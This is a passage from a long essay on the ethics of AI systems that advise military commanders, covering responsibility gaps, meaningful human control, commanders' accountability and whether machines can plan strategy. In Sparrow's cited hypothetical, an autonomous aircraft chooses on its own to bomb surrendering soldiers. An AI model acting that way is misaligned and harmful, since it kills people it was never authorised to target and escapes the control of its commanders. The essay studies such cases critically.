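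The analogy also reverses the ranks, because the machine advises the commander, whereas Grant was Sherman's superior and could answer for the result. After the army had reached the city, Sherman told visitors that Grant deserved "every bit of the credit". Grant would also have deserved the blame for a defeat. A machine can take neither credit nor blame, so anyone who relies on the analogy still has to say who would answer for the result. Simpson names the institution that authorised the machine.

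### What the duty leaves to the commander

Simpson's duty applies only where a military knows that the system's plan is better, yet he says nobody can know whether a surprising plan carried less risk than the human alternative. The two claims are compatible if the military's knowledge is about averages. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some people hallucinate. A regulator cannot tell from one patient's hallucination whether the drug is acceptably safe, but can count cases across a population. Similarly, an army might know that officers who follow the system do better on average than those who don't.

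It would have to average over the right cases, though. Suppose a system produces 1,000 plans in testing. 950 are ordinary and succeed 98 per cent of the time, while 50 are surprising and succeed 60 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 96 per cent, but the commander with the strange tank plan needs to know the rate for surprising plans. She also needs to know how often her officers' own plans would have succeeded in those same 50 situations. If their rate is 40 per cent, she should probably follow the machine, and if it is 80 per cent, she should not. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, doubts that plans can be scored this simply. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

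Nathan Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) partly supports this view. Wood argues that explanations mainly help engineers, and that soldiers in the field need to know when a system will work more than they need to know why. But he wants soldiers to train closely with a system until they can reliably predict its behaviour, whereas Simpson values advice that nobody could have predicted. The two views are compatible only if a commander can predict where the advice will be good without predicting what it will be. For example, a handler can trust a search dog in rubble without knowing which way it will turn.

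According to Simpson, once the commander has confirmed that the system suits her situation, she has little left to do but accept its advice. Confirming this is a real decision, because she has to judge whether this enemy and this town resemble the test conditions. But the duty to accept the advice gives her a poor incentive to judge well. If she complies and the crew dies, she is absolved, but if she refuses and soldiers die, she has to explain why she overruled a system known to be better. A commander who suspects that conditions have changed would therefore be safer from blame if she kept quiet.

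*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine leaves them only one option to accept. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or only one of them selectable, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all, though they rarely did. People with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. This does not refute Simpson, whose claim is about who is really responsible, and the study did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone. But the result suggests that when the person in the loop stops feeling responsible, people will not automatically hold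 someone else responsible instead, so an institution would have to accept that responsibility explicitly and in advance.

A commander could also take a middle course between complying with the advice and ignoring it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes letting a machine's output replace one's own reasons from treating it as one reason among others, and favours the latter. This would leave the commander a real decision, but if the system is better than she is and already has all her information, her changes will on average make its plans worse. They are more likely to help when she has information the system lacks, such as a ten-minute-old patrol report of enemy infantry in the streets where the tank is about to go.

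## The view that opaque decisions leave no one to answer for the killing

Simpson and Müller accept that a well-made machine may sometimes kill by mistake without anyone being to blame. Other philosophers see this as a reason to keep such machines out of war. Their argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a machine's maker and its user. The manual tells the user what the machine will do, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for what follows. People blame the owner if a candle used in the normal way burns down a house, but they blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to do that.

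Machines that learn upset this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he wants moral practice and the law to address the gap.

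Matthias also says that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as software that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist. A commander advised by a machine can be in the same position. Matthias dismisses reliability figures in a footnote, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. That seems too quick, since a firm that sold brakes knowing that three in a hundred would fail could not excuse itself by saying it never knew which cars would crash. There is a responsibility gap only if the harm was unpredictable in the particular case and it was reasonable to run the risk.

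### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI made the decision.

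The programmer may have warned the buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its choices may no longer reflect her work. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon chooses what to attack, whereas a stray shell has only missed its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame an officer whose orders did not determine the choice.

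The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Blame makes sense only for something that people could in principle punish, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a kind of person, so sending it to fight would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He concludes that using such machines is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

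Sparrow's case for excusing the commander is the weakest part of his argument. She chose to release a machine that she knew might choose badly, even if she did not pick the target herself. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve blame. The comparison counts against his case, since most people would blame a warlord more for arming children.

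### From weapons to advice

Sparrow notes that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark each approaching object as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire based on the machine's interpretation, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if that interpretation was wrong.

With an autonomous weapon, the main thing missing is human control, because no person chose to bomb the prisoners. When a machine only gives advice, a person approves the action but doesn't know why the machine recommended it. This version of the argument requires only that the recommendation be opaque, not that the machine have goals of its own.

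Suppose a planning system advises a commander to destroy a railway junction far behind enemy lines. Munitions pass through the junction, and her staff expect the strike to kill the twelve railway workers on the night shift. Other junctions carry more munitions, and neither the staff nor the developers can work out why the system recommended this one. Its record in exercises is excellent. She approves the strike, and the workers die. A week later the enemy government, which has taken the strike for the start of an invasion, shells a border city and kills 300 people. Her intelligence officers had seen no sign that it would respond this way, and nobody can tell whether the system had factored in this response.

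Matthias's control condition requires that a person be able to choose among suitable alternatives on the basis of the facts. Nobody forced the commander, she had a day to think, and she could reject the plan. But she could not sensibly change it, because she did not know what would go wrong if she picked another junction or waited until the shift had gone home.

The knowledge condition gives different results for the two groups of victims. She knew that the workers would probably die, but not what their deaths would achieve. That ignorance leaves her without a justification, unless the system's record can serve as one, and it does not excuse her. She did not foresee the deaths in the city, and her checks gave no warning of them, so her excuse for those deaths resembles that of the colonel whose carefully vetted informant lied.

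Whether anyone is to blame for the 300 deaths then depends on whether she should have approved the plan. If acting on a plan that nobody understands is reckless, she is to blame and there is no gap. If the system's record made her approval reasonable, she has an excuse, and so do the people who built and tested the system properly. Critics therefore cannot say both that she was reckless and that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, partly accept this, saying that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians unlawfully. A gap is more likely if her army trained and ordered her to rely on the system, because the decision to run the risk was then hardly hers.

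### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. The railway example can illustrate all four.

| Gap | What is missing | In the railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | This depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the system |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The commander cannot tell her officers or the workers' families why she had to strike this junction |
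| Public accountability | Officials' ability to justify a decision to a body that can question and judge them | The minister can tell parliament how the army tested the system, but not what the strike was for |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developers expect the commander to catch bad plans, and she assumes that the testers already have |

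Opaque strategy directly creates both accountability gaps, because each is an inability to give reasons. Both would remain even if the commander were clearly to blame, since a court could convict her without the families ever learning what the strike was for. Opacity does not create the gap in active responsibility in the same way, because an army could close that gap with clear duties and good training even if its plans stayed unreadable.

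Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in responsibility long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision. They also doubt that explainable algorithms would be enough. A complex system might be understandable only afterwards, to a few experts with plenty of time. An explanation then would come too late for the commander, though it would still help an inquiry.

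### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who worried about autonomous weapons adopted the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that people should keep control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own.

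The tracking condition adapts the idea of responding to reasons. It requires a decision-making system, which includes the people and procedures around the machine, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and to do so in situations that could have arisen as well as those that did. For example, the system would detect children if they were at a target and would not report any if there were none. A system can fail this condition despite a run of correct answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that classified photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

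The tracing condition adapts the idea of owning the process. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to a commander who accepts it but overestimates the system. The person need not be at the controls when the harm happens. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

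This definition does not require a person to approve every attack shortly before it happens, though some critics of autonomous weapons do require this. Approval alone is also not enough, as in the case of Simpson's gun operator.

Opacity makes it hard to show that a system meets the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say must hold "demonstrably and verifiably". If only the process is opaque, the staff can still test the system, for example by telling it that a school stands beside the junction and seeing whether the plan changes. If the significance of the plan is opaque too, the result is harder to interpret. If the system chose another location, the staff would learn that the school affected the plan, but not what was lost by moving the strike or whether the new plan still served the government's aim.

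The effect on tracing depends on how much a person has to understand. The testers might qualify if knowing how often the system succeeds is enough, but nobody in the railway example qualifies if someone has to grasp what a particular plan may lead to. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the condition better, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone who can prevent harm as well as someone to blame afterwards. They doubt that commanders can meet even the existing demands of autonomous weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who lists six matters a general would have to consider before using one, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

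### What the dead are owed

A separate argument would apply even if the system never made a mistake and someone always took the blame. Sparrow argues that the least people owe an enemy is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. Otherwise they treat him like vermin. His relatives are also entitled to know who decided to kill him and why.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* separates two claims in the wider debate about dignity. One is that nobody should reduce people to objects of calculation. The other is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation.

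The objection to calculation also applies to human staffs, since they too count expected deaths. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to express respect for enemy combatants. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), contends that this difference is illusory. The reply has a point, since a gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the people there.

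The demand for human deliberation is harder to dismiss. The gunner may not know why he is firing, but someone above him does and could explain it. In the railway example, nobody at any level could explain the decision. The commander can say that the system is usually right, which is a reason to trust it, but she cannot say why these twelve people had to die.

It is less clear how much this should matter. If opaque plans killed half as many people as explainable ones, a railway worker choosing beforehand might well prefer the lower risk to a better explanation. It would be hard to insist that he accept a greater chance of death so that someone could give reasons for it. The dignity argument therefore doesn't convincingly support an absolute ban, but it is stronger when nobody can show that the opaque plan saves lives.

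### Filling the gap by agreement

One reply is that someone could agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a president or general sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous machines do in war. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, much as a ship's captain answers for her officers. Because the signer consents, they argue, it is fair to punish her even if she did not cause the killing. She would also have good reason to be careful, and the machines should not be used if nobody is willing to sign.

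This would usefully settle who faces punishment, but it would not make that person deserve blame, just as a mother who agrees to pay her son's speeding fines is not to blame for his speeding. Champagne and Tonkens rely on informed consent, but a president who signs for an opaque system cannot know much about what she is accepting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who decides by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. But that person knows the odds and what each side stands for, whereas the president may know neither. The accountability gaps would also remain, because the president could resign or go to prison and still be unable to say what the strike was for.

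Another reply is that states and armies can answer for a killing as institutions. Simpson proposes passing responsibility to the institution that authorised the machine. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a company's ship that sinks after sloppy maintenance, poor work by the crew and the choice of an approved but riskier route. On traditional accounts, no individual or group of individuals is fully responsible for all the harm, so it is tempting to hold the company responsible. Like a company, a state can pay compensation, apologise and change its procedures long after the officers involved have retired.

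Punishing an organisation is harder. Champagne and Tonkens note that fining a company works only because it hurts people who stand to lose money. A fine on a defence ministry would fall on taxpayers, most of whom had nothing to do with the strike. An organisation also cannot give reasons that none of its members has. Investigators of the shipwreck could reconstruct the choice of route and the missed repairs, even if no one person had known about all of them. The army could explain why it bought the planning system, but it could not reconstruct why the system chose the junction, however many people it interviewed.

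### Living with the gap

Some philosophers think that certain gaps in responsibility do not need to be filled. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that if neither the machine nor any person is a fit target for blame, the demand to blame someone is misplaced. This is right about an earthquake, but it is less satisfying after a strike that someone ordered, because the victims can still ask why that person ordered it.

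Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable. But they object to how Simpson and Müller decide which gaps are acceptable, because it risks letting technical experts set the required level of safety. Engineers might honestly believe they had done everything reasonable when the public would disagree. Courts have faced the same problem with medical negligence, and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what counts as proper care.

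Danaher goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves a moral stain. For example, a doctor with two dying patients may have time to save only one. People cope by telling themselves that there is no real conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by deciding and living with the burden. Danaher thinks machines can reduce the psychological and moral harm of passing the choice on, though he does not claim that doing so is always a good idea.

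War is full of such choices, such as when a commander can defend only one of two towns. But Danaher's reason for welcoming a gap applies only if people know that the choice was tragic. If nobody can tell which options the machine rejected, nobody can tell whether the railway strike was a terrible necessity or a mistake. The burden of deciding may also make commanders more reluctant to kill. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming an algorithm. Outsiders could mistake this for the relief Danaher describes.

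### Bans and reserved decisions

People who hold this view want different limits on autonomous weapons. Sparrow rejects any use of them for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In an open letter, more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015, according to a Human Rights Watch overview that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are open to such weapons in suitable operations, provided that armies train commanders to understand them and to feel responsible for what the weapons do.

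The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2016 for people to know how a weapon system functions. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and that they restrict the rest. These proposals cover weapons that strike without a further human decision, so they would not stop a commander from approving an opaque plan. But the reason for prohibiting weapons with effects people cannot explain seems to apply to such a plan too.

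*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapts the demand to advice by calling for "meaningful human deliberation", which requires that people have enough time and awareness of a system's limits to assess and compare the courses of action it proposes. For strategy, this suggests that a commander should order killing only if someone in the chain of command can explain what it is meant to achieve and why it is necessary. The rule would allow Simpson's tank plan if someone could give the commander the two missing facts in time, but it would forbid the strike on the railway junction. An army that adopted the rule would lose any good plans that nobody could explain, and how much this hurt the army would depend on how many such plans there are.

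## The view that command remains a human task and a human responsibility

The officers and defence scholars who want command to remain human give a moral reason and a practical one. They argue that a commander cannot hand her responsibility to anyone or anything else, and that strategy requires something machines lack.

The claim that command is a human task and the claim that it is a human responsibility can each hold without the other. If a machine became better than any general at every part of strategy, a commander who approved its plan would still have given the order, so she might still be responsible for it. If machines remain poor strategists and a human staff does all the thinking, forty officers might each shape a small part of a disastrous plan, and it is still unclear who should answer for it.

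*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds wide agreement that people should stay in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. There is less agreement about why or what kind of control they should have. The reasons matter because better machines would weaken the practical reasons for human control but not the moral ones.

### The moral car wash

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the U.S. Navy's nuclear submarines, told Congress in 1961 that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with this remark. Filler thinks the most pressing danger of military AI is that it gives commanders an excuse. A data feed, a classifier, a confidence score and a validation check come between the officer and the killing, so she may feel that the system authorised the strike and she merely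 passed it on. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". Senior leaders can use it too, by claiming they lacked knowledge or control and leaving the blame to people below them.

Filler denies that AI inherently creates a responsibility gap. He argues that if nobody answers for a strike, an institution either chose that arrangement or was negligent. He adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can at least record what information it used and which options it rejected. Such a record would help investigators, but they could not learn from it why a neural network ranked one option above another.

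Filler bases his view of command on the captain of a ship. Under U.S. Navy regulations, she is responsible for the ship even while she is asleep. If there is a negligent collision, the navy relieves her of command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler thinks the same principle should apply when commanders delegate work to software. If events move too fast for a commander to intervene, she has to exercise her responsibility earlier, when she sets the system's limits and authorises its use.

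The example supports accountability better than it supports blame. The captain may deserve to lose her post without deserving punishment for the deaths. She also knows how to steer a ship and could have tested her watch officers herself, whereas a commander may have had no part in choosing or testing the planning system.

Filler thinks a conscientious commander can use AI. He borrows the idea of "dirty hands" from political philosophy, which holds that a leader may have to do harm to prevent something worse and still carries a moral burden for it. If a commander can choose between a slow, familiar human process and a newer, tightly constrained AI system that is better at telling soldiers from civilians, and she picks the familiar process to keep her conscience clean, she accepts deaths that she could have avoided. Simpson also thinks it can be wrong to refuse better advice, but he would absolve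 a commander who followed it, whereas Filler holds her responsible for the deaths whichever process she chooses.

Filler is less clear about how much the commander has to understand. He says that commanders must know how and why a system produces a recommendation, but he also sets a standard of "epistemic competence", which requires only enough understanding to know how far to trust the system, including the gaps in its training data and the ways it tends to fail. The commander who approved the strike on the railway junction could have met this standard even though nobody could have told her why the system recommended that junction. If competence is enough, Filler is close to Simpson about what she may do, though not about who answers for it, but he is closer to the critics who would forbid the strike if she also has to know the reasons for the recommendation.

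### Judgement, handlers and moral skill

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can use such systems responsibly if they have good character, trained judgement and a minimum knowledge of what the system does. It draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires when no rule settles it. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, but an officer might notice that the soldier is unarmed and bathing in a river, and decide not to attack him.

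Wood and Rebera say that nobody could code this ability, because if people could, they would probably have done so already. That is a good argument against written rules, but a neural network learns from examples and can pick up distinctions that nobody knows how to write down, so it doesn't follow that machines could never learn to notice the bather.

They also describe an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator watches the video, sees no weapon, and prevents a tragedy. Her judgement works because she can look at the facts for herself, but a commander who receives a strategic plan cannot see in advance how the war will turn out.

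In the companion paper *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler cannot read the dog's mind, but she learns its habits, decides where to take it, and is responsible for what it does. Wood distinguishes trust in performance, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A system might hit enemy vehicles every time while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Another might deserve more moral trust because its designers built in restraint, even though that restraint makes it strike less reliably. The same drone might suit an army in a major battle but be unacceptable to peacekeepers.

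The proposal makes it clear who is responsible, and it suits systems with a narrow job. A handler knows what a search dog is looking for and can see whether the dog has found it, but a commander may not know what a system's strategic plan is meant to achieve or whether it has worked. Commanders also need time to become familiar with a system. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain it within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version, so commanders may have to keep familiarizing themselves with new versions.

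Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that repeatedly deferring to a machine shapes an officer's character. They draw on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. An officer who accepts the machine's recommendation every day for two years gets no practice in judging for herself. Ringquist and Thompson call the result moral deskilling, and it could happen even if every recommendation were better than her own decision would have been. She might also know that she ought to think a case through but take the quick answer anyway, which Aristotle called *akrasia*, or weakness of will. They add that ignoring useful tools would also show a lack of prudence.

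Ringquist and Thompson's argument that using AI could erode officers' moral skill is plausible, but it doesn't show that officers are losing that skill. They discuss how Israeli forces used AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but decline to judge whether it affected the officers' moral skill. If they are right about the danger, an army could keep holding its commanders responsible while weakening the skill that makes it fair to do so.

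### The danger of making scapegoats

The moral ground can also be unfair to commanders whose skills are intact. Filler mentions the fear that they will become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", blamed for decisions that machines have in effect made. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes how this could happen through a "triage trap", in which AI sorts the options before a commander sees them. Suppose the software discards a local ceasefire because similar proposals scored badly in training, and shows the commander three ways to assault a town. It seems unfair to blame her for not choosing a ceasefire she never saw if she had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

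Filler would reply that ignorance is no excuse, because an officer who cannot say when a system is reliable should not authorise it. That is a fair answer to a general who chose the system, but less fair to a major whose superiors ordered her to use it and set how quickly she had to decide.

Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority suggests a better answer. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. Under this division, the major must give her reasons for the assault she approved, but the people who decided how the software would filter options bear most of the blame for the missing ceasefire option. The major becomes a scapegoat only if an army applies the principle to her and nobody above her. But if nobody at any level could have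 foreseen the harm, the principle determines who must answer questions about it and doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

### Prediction and judgement

The practical case for keeping command human depends on what machines can do. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They define prediction as using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement, in their sense, is deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

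Jon Lindsay, of Georgia Tech, illustrates the difference with an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much she dislikes carrying it. She should take it if

p × W > H

where p is the chance of rain, W is how bad it would be to get wet, and H is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Suppose p is 0.3 and H is 2. Someone for whom W is 10 should take the umbrella, since 3 is more than 2, and someone for whom W is 5 should leave it, since 1.5 is less than 2. The forecast is the same for both. Similarly, a system might estimate a 30 per cent chance that bombing a power station will bring the enemy to negotiate, but it cannot decide how many unheated homes that chance is worth.

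When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to increase the demand for human judgement in the same way. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they sort military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
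| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

If people can specify their judgements in advance, a machine can apply them to any number of cases. Specifying them is difficult in strategy because aims change during a war. A government might start fighting for a whole province and settle for one port after ten thousand deaths, and it could hardly have specified that decision beforehand.

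Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect an enemy to attack judgement directly, by spreading disinformation or dividing allies. If a machine becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. As a result, they think junior soldiers will need to make more political judgements. This complicates the moral argument for human command, because it is harder to say who made a decision when more people contributed to it.

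The division between prediction and judgement is hard to dispute, but it may leave people with little to do. A machine could estimate what citizens would accept, but adopting that estimate as policy would still be a human choice. A government could make that choice, review it every month, and leave all the planning to the machine. Anyone who argues on practical grounds that people must do more than this needs some reason to think that machines would plan badly.

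### Why war is hard to automate

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that command remains a human task because commercial AI depends on institutions that are unreliable in war. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, and laws, contracts and shared technical standards keep such data reliable. In war, the enemy lies, hides and breaks agreements, and a bridge shown on the map may be gone.

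Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning, and finds that most of them rarely hold. Wars differ too much to supply many comparable examples, and people disagree about the goals, so there is no clear measure of success. Commanders also have to explain their decisions. What the machine learns should not change quickly, but many people expect AI to make war change faster. War seems to meet the condition that errors are tolerable, except in hostage rescues and nuclear operations.

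He finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Armed forces normally fix software problems in the field. During the Vietnam War, for example, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

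Lindsay accepts that military AI can work well on stable, well-defined problems. Johnson goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), denying that AI can reliably even help people understand the strategic environment. That claim is harder to defend, since a tool can be useful to a staff without being able to replace it.

### The wet lawn and the missing island

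Wilcox and Metcalf reply to Hill and Blair's *Alien Oracles* that language models are not yet fit for planning at the higher levels of war. In an exercise at the U.S. Army War College, the models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember long exchanges. Hill and Blair were writing about more advanced systems, so these faults don't refute their argument. But Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that command requires abductive reasoning, and that generative AI cannot do this because of its design.

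In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) explain abduction with the example of a wet lawn. Deduction goes from a cause to its certain effect. If rain always wets the lawn and it has rained, the lawn is wet. Induction generalises from many observations of wet lawns to a rule about them. Abduction goes from the wet lawn to a possible explanation, such as rain, though a sprinkler would explain it too. An intelligence officer reasons inductively if she concludes that jamming is a sign of attack because the enemy jammed radios before each of its last six attacks. She reasons abductively if the enemy's field kitchens suddenly move and she asks what could explain it.

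Wilcox and Metcalf use the word more broadly, for deciding what to do when faced with the unknown. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions made since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. They infer that a machine trained to find patterns in the past will fail when a war brings something new.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw their evidence from a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025. Trainee army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, a system made by Scale AI. The students ended with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither the students' work nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan, which China claims and which any American policy towards China has to consider. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from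 the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could not introduce a consideration that nothing in the scenario had suggested.

The exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of abduction. The facilitator caught the omission by noticing a pattern across several classes, which is induction. Taiwan also comes up so often in writing about China and the United States that a model trained on such writing could have suggested it without abduction. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and much stronger models have followed. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and say the technology has already advanced. Their other exercise that month, in which a team deferred to a flawed machine plan, is better evidence about people than about machines.

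### Claims about machines go out of date

Claims about what machines cannot do have often proved wrong within a few years. In 2023 an article in Military Strategy Magazine presented the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop's argument that computation can never produce understanding. The article warned that, if Bishop was right, AI would always be prone to absurd mistakes and could never transfer knowledge from one field to another. One of its examples was a military sensor that failed to detect marines who approached under cardboard boxes. Three years later, a single model can write software, interpret a photograph and draft a military plan, and machines have produced original mathematics. Parts of Lindsay's list of eight conditions are also dated. One condition is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or common sense, but these were harder for the machine learning of the 2010s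 than they are for current models.

The claim about abduction is also weakening. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason abductively, because the models produce likely text without checking their explanations against the world. But they accept that models often suggest plausible explanations and can pick the best one from a list. This could be enough for a commander whose staff checked the explanations.

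*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey published in April, still described abductive reasoning in language models as being at an early stage. In November, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of eight models on 27 sets of problems. The top score was 94 per cent when the models had to choose the explanation that best connected two events in a story. They did worse at revising their conclusions. In one task, they received evidence about a cyber-attack in batches and named the likely attacker after each one, but they rarely changed their first answer. That would be a serious fault in war, where first reports are often wrong. However, the eight did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and for the cyber-attack task the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum.

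Opinion is divided even at the Army War College. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, considers AI particularly valuable for abductive reasoning. In his example, a model detects that some armoured vehicles are too spread out to be defending and too irregularly placed to be attacking. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable nearby, and the model searches other intelligence for signs of either. Pfaff distinguishes puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries such as an enemy's intentions, where people may never know whether they have found the answer. He leaves the mysteries to commanders and says that people must still judge and accept responsibility. He rejects Wilcox and Metcalf's claim about machines but agrees with them that people should command.

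Parnas's objections have held up better than most because they are mainly about war. However clever a machine becomes, nobody can rehearse a real war or stop the enemy from changing plans. But these difficulties affect human strategists too, so they do not show that people will always plan better than machines.

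## Whether machines reach strategic ideas that people cannot grasp

If machines come to plan some wars better than people, it matters whether people can understand the better plans. The four views lead to different expectations. Kissinger's argument, in its strongest form, implies that even the best human experts will be unable to understand some winning ideas, however well they are taught and however long they have. Simpson's argument, like Hill and Blair's, requires only that a staff cannot work out some ideas before the decision is due. Critics of opaque killing do not predict how common such ideas will be, but a rule that someone must be able to explain each strike would constrain an army little if such ideas are rare and a great deal if they are common. Wilcox and Metcalf, who want command to stay human, expect machines trained on the past to repeat it, so they should expect few new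 ideas of any kind.

Wars cannot be rerun to test whether machines reach strategic ideas that people cannot grasp, so the available evidence comes from games, mathematics and simulated crises. In each case, a machine's idea might be merely unfamiliar, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, or too long to follow, or impossible to express in human concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

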